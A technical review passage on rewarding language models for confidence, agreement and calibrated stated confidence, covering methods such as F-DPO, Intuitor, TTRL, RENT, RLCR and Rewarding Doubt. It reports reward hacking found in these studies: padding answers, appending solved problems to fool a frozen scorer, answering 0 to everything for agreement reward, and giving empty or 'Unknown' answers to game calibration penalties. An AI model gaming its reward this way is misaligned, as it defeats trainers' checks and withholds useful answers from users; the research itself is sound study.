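1. Fine-tune Llama 2 7B to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Have this model write answers to a set of prompts.
3. Label each answer with FActScore, adding 2 for every true claim and subtracting 3 for every false one.
4. Train the scorer, which also starts from Llama 2 7B, on these labelled answers.

The writer and the scorer have the same knowledge. On subjects unfamiliar to both, the writer mostly makes things up, so most of the scorer's unfamiliar training examples have low labels. The scorer therefore learns to give low scores when it cannot tell whether a claim is true. The standard scorer in the comparison instead learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which contain many true claims that Llama 2 cannot recognize as true.

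The scale of +2 and −3 also avoids the problem with averages. A claim with probability $p$ of being true adds $2p - 3(1-p)$ to the expected total reward, so each additional claim raises that total if $p$ is above 0.6.

On unfamiliar subjects, the standard scorer greatly overestimated the reward and the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then used each scorer for reinforcement learning:

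| Training | Biographies: share of claims true | Plots: share of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard scorer | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative scorer | 64% | 80% |

Training with either scorer produced a similar number of true claims, at least as many as SFT did, so the conservative scorer's advantage came from fewer false claims. However, the answers became vaguer on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named the two sisters and invented a town called Eastport as the setting. The model trained with the conservative scorer wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

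Low scores on unfamiliar claims may not have caused the whole gain. The conservative scorer also learned from text similar to what it later scored, while the standard scorer learned from another model's writing, and that difference alone could have made the conservative scorer more accurate. Training the scorer on the model's own answers, as Li and colleagues later did, provides both benefits.

### Ranking by an outside judge

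Some methods correct the ranking without any measure of confidence. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, start from ordinary preference pairs, in which raters sometimes prefer a fluent falsehood to a plain truth. Their method, F-DPO, has GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also changes the DPO loss:

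$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)-\beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the better answer is factual and 0 if the labels are equal. In ordinary DPO, a pair changes the model less once the model favors the better answer. With $\lambda = 100$, pairs whose labels differ keep changing the model until it favors the factual answer very strongly.

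F-DPO lowered hallucination rates in six of seven models. In the seventh, Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. For Qwen3 8B, the rate was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Swapping pairs alone lowered it only to 28.0%, while the extra term alone lowered it to 15.0%. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the concern that human-style preferences can reward confident errors.

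These rates are not comparable with the precision figures for the other methods, because GPT-4o-mini graded each test answer from 0 to 10 and any answer below 5 counted as hallucinated. The same model had supplied the training labels, so F-DPO may partly have learned to match its judgments. However, Qwen2.5 14B also improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't require a judge.

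## When rewarding confidence makes a model surer but not more accurate

A confidence reward can improve biographies by changing which facts the model states, but the model has no such choice when it answers a short question. Unless it refuses, training can only change how often it gives each possible answer. Short answers are therefore the hardest test of the fourth premise, that rewarding confidence makes answers more accurate and not just more confident.

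### Raising probabilities to a power

Suppose the reward for an answer is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting this into the exact solution for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

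Training raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. The power is 2 for $\beta = 1$ and 11 for $\beta = 0.1$. This moves probability from less likely answers to more likely ones without changing their ranking, so the model's most likely answer stays the same. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model toward the responses it is already more certain of.

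Suppose a model answers the first of two questions correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. On the second question, it gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% and a different wrong answer 20%. The table shows the effect of sharpening, in percent. Agreement is the share of the most common answer.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Power | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Average accuracy | Average agreement |
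|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 60 | 35 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 69 | 34 | 51 | 62 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 88 | 22 | 55 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 99 | 6 | 52 | 96 |
| Close to 0 | Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Full sharpening nearly doubles agreement and adds 2.5 points of accuracy, but it also destroys useful information. Before training, the lower agreement on the second question was a sign that the answer might be wrong, but afterwards the model is equally sure of both answers.

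Accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls. The right answer to the first question starts with a larger lead (60 to 40) than the wrong answer to the second (45 to 35), so its lead widens sooner. A confidence reward can therefore raise accuracy at first and lower it later, even if nothing goes wrong in training.

A fully sharpened model gets a question right only if its most common answer was already right, so its accuracy equals that of a majority vote among its original answers. That can be lower than the accuracy of a single answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested, and that neither the agreement among a few samples nor their token entropy predicted where voting would do no harm.

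The scorer is usually the model being trained, so the reward changes as the model's probabilities change. If each round of training reached its optimum before the trainer updated the scorer, a model at power $a$ would move to power $1 + a/\beta$. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the power grows without limit over repeated rounds, so the KL penalty slows the sharpening but never stops it.

Rewarding agreement has the same result. The usual version gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the most common answer's probability then approaches 1, provided it stays the most common. In the paper's test on four mathematics problems, that answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 training steps.

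### Three methods that raised scores in mathematics

Despite this, in 2025 several groups reported large gains from training on confidence or agreement alone. All of them used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

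$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Training Qwen2.5 3B with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems, without using the answers, raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 54.4% to 61.2%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it to 63.6%. Intuitor also raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewarding correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

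*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, a method whose reward is the negative entropy of the same next-token distributions, averaged over the response. The reward is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model using agreement among its own answers. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training uses 32 of the solutions. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math 7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school math competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500.

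Prabhudesai and colleagues compared all three rewards on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, along with two baselines. One rewards the model only for formatting its answer correctly, and the other gives rewards at random. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, AMC contains problems from another competition, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The averages for the first and third rows are calculated from the other columns, and all figures are percentages.

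| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
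| Negative entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Random rewards account for about a third of RENT's gain and nearly half of the gain from the other two methods. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 questions. The RENT models also trained on the questions used to test them, except on GSM8K, where RENT beat the format reward for only three of six models.

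### Where the gains come from

If these methods only sharpened the original answers, the trained model could not beat the original model's majority vote. But it can. He and colleagues took up to 1,024 answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and the vote was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one for AMC in the original TTRL results.)

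Part of the explanation is that the original models could often solve a problem but failed to present the answer. Before TTRL, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty must have been limiting its accuracy. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens out of a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems rose to 71%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 17 points.

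In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded Qwen2.5 3B's MATH500 answers both with and without requiring the correct format. In the first 20 steps of training with self-certainty as the reward, the number of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 260 to 288. The number of correct answers in any format fell from 291 to 289, and then to 261 by step 40. The early gain therefore came from putting more answers in the required box rather than from solving more problems.

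Such gains can occur even when almost all the labels are wrong. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was wrong for almost all of them. The model became surer of its wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on AIME and AMC rose.

TTRL's inventors offer a different explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME, the majority label was right only 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the rewards were the same as with the true label. When the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the wrong label too, and they correctly receive zero. If the label is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

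$$1 - p_{\text{label}} - p_{\text{right}}$$

where $p_{\text{label}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of the majority answer and the right answer. If the majority answer has a share of 17% and the right one 5%, 78% of the rewards are correct. However, every answer that earns a 1 is still wrong. On that question, training makes the model more likely to repeat the wrong label, however many of the zeros are correct. Lucky hits may limit the damage, but they cannot teach the right answer.

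When a model writes out its reasoning, sharpening can also change which final answer is most likely, because the power formula applies to whole solutions and several solutions can lead to the same answer. Suppose that ten solutions with a probability of 5% each lead to the right answer, and a single solution with a probability of 30% leads to a wrong one. The right answer is initially more likely, at 50% to 30%. Squaring each solution's probability and adding the results for each answer gives 0.025 for the right answer and 0.09 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. Sharpening can just as easily shift the preference from a wrong answer to the right one. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability of the solution's tokens as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of its initial answer. In the other three,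 its preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

### Early gains, then collapse

With longer training, the gains often disappear. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, in percent, as Zhang and colleagues trained three models on self-certainty.

| Training steps | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
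| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 |

The pretrained model lost its gain within 40 steps, before it had seen all 7,500 training problems once. The instruction-tuned model already formatted its answers well, so it had little to gain and only got worse. The model with extra mathematics training kept improving. Qwen3 4B, trained with an entropy reward, was another exception. It rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over the same 80 steps, although it fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025.

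Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. During training, most of the models used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often come before a model rechecks a step. At first, using fewer of these words stops a model from running out of space while rechecking a finished solution. Later, the model also stops checking steps that are wrong.

He et al. tested five confidence rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied the main training settings. Accuracy rose and then fell for nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so it could not be used to detect the collapse.

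The rewards failed in different ways. The reward that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens led to very short answers. The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so the model learned to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

Agreement rewards can also produce an answer that was never the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports this in Qwen2.5 3B, trained by majority vote on science questions. After 846 steps, the model answered 0 to unrelated problems and received the full reward because all its samples agreed. In one problem, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The proof of convergence does not cover this case, because it treats each question separately and assumes that the majority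 answer never changes. A model trained on many questions at once can learn to give them all the same answer, which makes its samples agree on every question.

Using a larger model didn't prevent collapse in these experiments, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Sampling more answers per question makes the vote more reliable, but runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning that used correct answers.

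### From mathematics to facts

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy rewards help only when the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence tracks correctness on the questions at hand. Mathematics often meets the first condition because a model can work out an answer it has never seen, whereas it can't work out the nickname of Yo-Yo Ma's cello if it never stored that fact.

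Reasoning can still help with facts that the model has stored but fails to recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that writing out reasoning helped models give correct answers that they effectively could not give without it, partly because related facts led them to the answer. Invented facts in the reasoning made the final answer less accurate. A confidence reward could therefore improve accuracy if it encouraged useful recall, but reduce it if it made the model surer of an invented step. Intuitor made Qwen2.5 3B's reasoning longer, while the probability reward made answers so short that they left little room for recall.

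No published study seems to have trained a model on confidence alone to answer short factual questions from memory. The nearest results come from exams that need both knowledge and reasoning, and the gains are small. Across the six models in TTRL's main experiment, accuracy rose by an average of 24 points on MATH-500 but only 2.4 on GPQA, where one model got worse. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 37.7% to 37.9%, while training on correct mathematics answers raised it to 40.3%. Neither model had trained on exam questions, so these scores measure transfer from mathematics.

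Majority voting shows how much sharpening could improve accuracy on trivia. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a version of Qwen3 14B trained to state its confidence answered about 75% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The majority vote over 16 samples was correct on 78.6%, and at least one sample was correct on 87.2%. Full sharpening would therefore add less than four points, and on a further 8.6% of the questions it would suppress a correct answer that the model sometimes gives. A user can get most of the benefit without training by always taking the model's most probable answer.

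Wrong answers to factual questions may also vary less than wrong answers to competition problems. An agreement reward would further raise Gemma's confidence in its wrong answer that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of voting into two kinds. One comes from drawing too few samples, and more samples reduce it. The other occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and in general nobody can detect this without outside information.

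Training may also sharpen short answers faster. If the reward is the average log-probability per token from a frozen model, the power for an answer of $|y|$ tokens is $1 + 1/(\beta|y|)$. With $\beta = 0.005$, the value in the Intuitor experiments, the power is 1.4 for a 500-token solution and 101 for a two-token name. The same $\beta$ that sharpens mathematical reasoning only slightly could make a model almost completely certain of its factual answers.

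*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used supervised training instead of a reward to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on the agreement among ten samples. The stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Even training meant only to teach a model to report agreement can therefore make its answers less accurate.

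*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of stored knowledge on simple questions answered without written reasoning. But when the model ranks the correct answer second, the reward has to favor that answer over the first, and a reward for confidence favors the first.

### Remedies

A model can learn to exploit a frozen scorer. When Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training began, after about 100 steps, to add an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable in the same test when the scorer was updated along with the model. In theory, freezing the scorer should help, because the power then stays finite. But the updated scorer kept giving correct solutions higher certainty than wrong ones, which full sharpening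 would prevent, so training had evidently not reached full sharpening.

He and colleagues froze the votes instead of the scorer. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems once, then trained the model toward the majority answers for 1,024 updates. Agreement reached 100%, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. FactTune-MC also uses a frozen scorer, but its fixed set of training answers gives the model less chance to learn such tricks. Short factual answers also leave little room for padding, but freezing the scorer would not correct a confident misconception.

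Adding a stronger KL penalty ($\beta = 0.005$) delayed the collapse under majority voting by only about 40 steps.

Early stopping has better support. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training by majority vote roughly doubled average accuracy on three held-out tests at its peak, before a collapse on one of the training sets. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to find the peak. The trainer cannot copy the number of steps from another model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while some Qwen models remained stable for hundreds of steps. The instruction-tuned model in *No Free Lunch* performed best before the first training step.

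Training on few problems also prevents collapse. He et al. trained every run for 600 steps and varied only the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. With few problems, the model changed much less overall, probably because it learned those answers individually instead of learning a general habit. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models the effect by linking many problems through a shared parameter, and derives a threshold for the number of problems. Such a limit fits the success of TTRL, which trains on small test sets, but it rules out confidence rewards for training on large collections of problems.

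Some newer methods use the votes more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when a vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and some of the benchmarks tested knowledge. Neither method helps when a model is consistently wrong, because consistent errors produce the strongest consensus.

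*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and how checking answers with an external tool can correct it. In one experiment, models checked their own answers to arithmetic puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. These puzzles are difficult to solve, but a single calculation is enough to check a solution. The model at first learned to get wrong answers past its own checks, but then it recovered and its accuracy kept rising. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned version rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

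Factual claims are rarely so easy to test. A model can sometimes recognize an answer that it fails to recall, so self-checking might help, but the model would also approve its own misconceptions. A reliable check needs a document or a reference answer, as in FactTune-FS. It is unclear how many such checks training would need to keep a confidence reward from reinforcing false beliefs. Each check corrects only the answer it covers, unless the model also learns from it when its confidence is reliable.

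## Rewarding a model for stating accurate confidence

A trainer who can check a model's answers can use the checks to train it to state its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and states how likely it is to be correct, and the reward depends on how well that number matches the result of the check. Unlike the confidence rewards described so far, this one gives the lowest possible score to a wrong answer stated with complete certainty, such as that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute. However, the trainer needs a known answer, or some other reliable check, for every training question.

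### Why the reward needs a point for being right

Most of these methods use the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even when $q = p$. It peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model trained on the penalty alone can therefore get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of zero.

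Adding one point for a correct answer removes this loophole. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Take again the calibrated model that gives 1955 a probability of 0.7 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth and 1953 a probability of 0.3. Under the penalty alone, both years have an expected score of −0.21, and nonsense does better with 0. With the extra point, 1955 scores 0.49, 1953 scores 0.09 and nonsense still scores 0.

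The logarithmic score, $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper, but adding one point for a right answer doesn't stop it from sometimes rewarding nonsense more than an honest attempt. An answer that has a 0.5 probability of being right, and is given with that confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a nonsense answer given with zero confidence gets 0.

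Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, derive a general test for whether a reward scheme encourages correct answers. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the scheme is proper and the model's stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Becoming more accurate therefore never lowers the expected reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. For the Brier penalty alone, the difference is $2p - 1$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. Adding one point for a right answer raises the difference to $2p$, which is never negative.

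### RLCR: correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward equal to the sum of the correctness point and the Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

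Damani and colleagues ran most of their experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both relevant paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model had to learn when the text was insufficient. The test questions all had both relevant paragraphs. They also trained a model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, with accuracy in percent. "Other tasks" shows the average over five or six datasets that the model did not train on.

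| Model and training data | Reward | Trained task: accuracy | Trained task: ECE | Trained task: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B, HotpotQA | Correctness | 61.7 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 50.8 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
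| OLMo 2 7B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 61.3 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 49.3 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | Correctness | 62.7 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 65.5 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 61.8 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 65.6 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Correctness | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Calibration error fell and the ordering of answers by confidence improved in every comparison. Accuracy on the trained tasks fell slightly each time, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. On the other tasks the results were mixed, with a gain of 2.3 points for the first model and changes of −1.5, +0.1 and −1.6 points in the remaining three comparisons.

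The model trained on correctness alone nearly always stated a confidence above 0.9, so its stated confidence ranked HotpotQA answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). But its token probabilities for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. On this dataset, the token probabilities already gave a usable ranking, and RLCR added a number that a reader can interpret. On the other tasks, RLCR also ranked answers better than token probability did (0.68 against 0.60).

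The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

RLCR's calibration is still weak outside the training task. When sampled repeatedly on one question, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 1. Average calibration can also be misleading. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, only because it always states a high confidence and all the models scored about 90% on that test.

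Damani and colleagues also trained one mathematics model to imitate written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR. This improved its calibration on the other tasks but lowered its accuracy on them to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

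### Rewarding Doubt: training only the number

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) avoid the loophole in another way. The model first answers the question, and training then treats that answer as fixed. Only the tokens that state the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, receive the reward. Since the model cannot raise its score by changing the answer, they can safely use the logarithmic score without adding a point for correctness. The penalty for a wrong answer given with full confidence would be infinite, so they clip the confidence, expressed as a probability, to slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

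They trained on TriviaQA without supplying any documents, so the model had to answer from memory. Each arrow in the table goes from the original model's stated confidence to the result after training.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 → 63.1 | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 → 65.0 | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.9 → 41.9 | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
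| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4 → 52.8 | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9 → 68.3 | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 |

Accuracy barely changes, as intended, though small shifts are possible because training changes weights that the model also uses to answer. The gain in AUROC is much larger than RLCR's. For Llama 3 8B, the confidence stated after training separated right answers from wrong ones better than sampling agreement (0.821) or a probe (0.817), and it takes only a few extra tokens to produce. These small models evidently had far more information about their own reliability on trivia than they expressed when asked before training.

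Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 0.448 to 0.115, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but its calibration error stayed at about 0.29. A filter could therefore use the model's stated confidence to rank CommonsenseQA answers, but that confidence is still not a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

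### How models game the reward

Tan and colleagues compared different rewards for training a model on both its answers and its confidence. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, in percent, after training with six of them. "Modified HotpotQA" is HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question, which makes a question harder if those paragraphs were relevant. DeepMath and BigMath are collections of math problems.

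| Reward | If right | If wrong | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier penalty only | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Point and log score | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
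| Point and double Brier penalty | $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Point and weak log score | $1+0.19\ln q$ | $0.19\ln(1-q)$ | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |
| Point and Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |

When trained with the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving correct answers. Damani and colleagues found that the same happened to a model they had already trained to answer correctly. That model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

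The double Brier penalty fails more subtly, by training the model to withhold any guess that has less than an even chance of being right. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states its confidence as $p$, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$. A model with a 40% chance of naming the right person therefore expects −0.08 for its best guess, but 0 for answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward is one point for a right answer plus the full log score, the cut-off rises to about 65%. The results fit these figures. Compared with training on correctness alone, the double penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The log score reduced it further at every level of difficulty.

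The double penalty leads a model to answer "Unknown" even when its guess has a 40% chance of being right. A user who saw that guess with an accurate "40%" beside it could decide whether to use it, though they might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 2% chance of being right. This kind of gaming is also hard to spot, because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model gives up on the hard questions while improving on the rest.

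Whether a model learns to exploit the loophole depends on the data. On the original HotpotQA, the two partly flawed rewards did little harm, and accuracy stayed near 65%. On DeepMath, both drove accuracy to zero, even though training on correctness alone produced a model that solved about half of the easy problems. One possible reason is that the model solved fewer of them at the start, so giving up earned more reward than attempting an answer on nearly every problem, and the model made too few attempts to improve. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on HotpotQA with the point and the log score. Its accuracy did not collapse, but it was slightly lower than with RLCR (59.5% against 62.1%).

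The weak log score still fails the general test in principle, but only for answers with about a 1% chance of being right or less, and Tan and colleagues found no sign of gaming. Most rewards that pass the test kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The clear exception was a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, under which accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%. Passing the test therefore rules out one incentive to answer badly but does not guarantee that training will go well.

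That last reward also punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, while the Brier penalty lowers it by 0.04 in both cases. In the experiments, models trained with such asymmetric rewards tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. A trainer who considers a confident error worse than an answer lost to underconfidence can use this asymmetry.

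### A confidence for every claim

A single number says little about a biography with twenty claims. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, therefore have the model reason about a request, list the claims it could make with a confidence for each, and then write an answer from the claims above a chosen threshold. They call the method CURE and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in four steps:

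1. The model imitates examples in this format. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, has corrected the confidence numbers in them to match a check of each claim against retrieved evidence.
2. Reinforcement learning teaches it to list claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
3. For calibration, the larger model corrects the confidence numbers in the model's own outputs, along with the reasoning about doubt, and leaves the claims unchanged. The corrected and original versions form a preference pair for DPO.
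4. For accuracy, reinforcement learning gives 0.4 for each true claim and −0.6 for each false one. The reward acts only on the words of the claims. It skips the tokens that express confidence, so this step does not directly train the model to raise its numbers.

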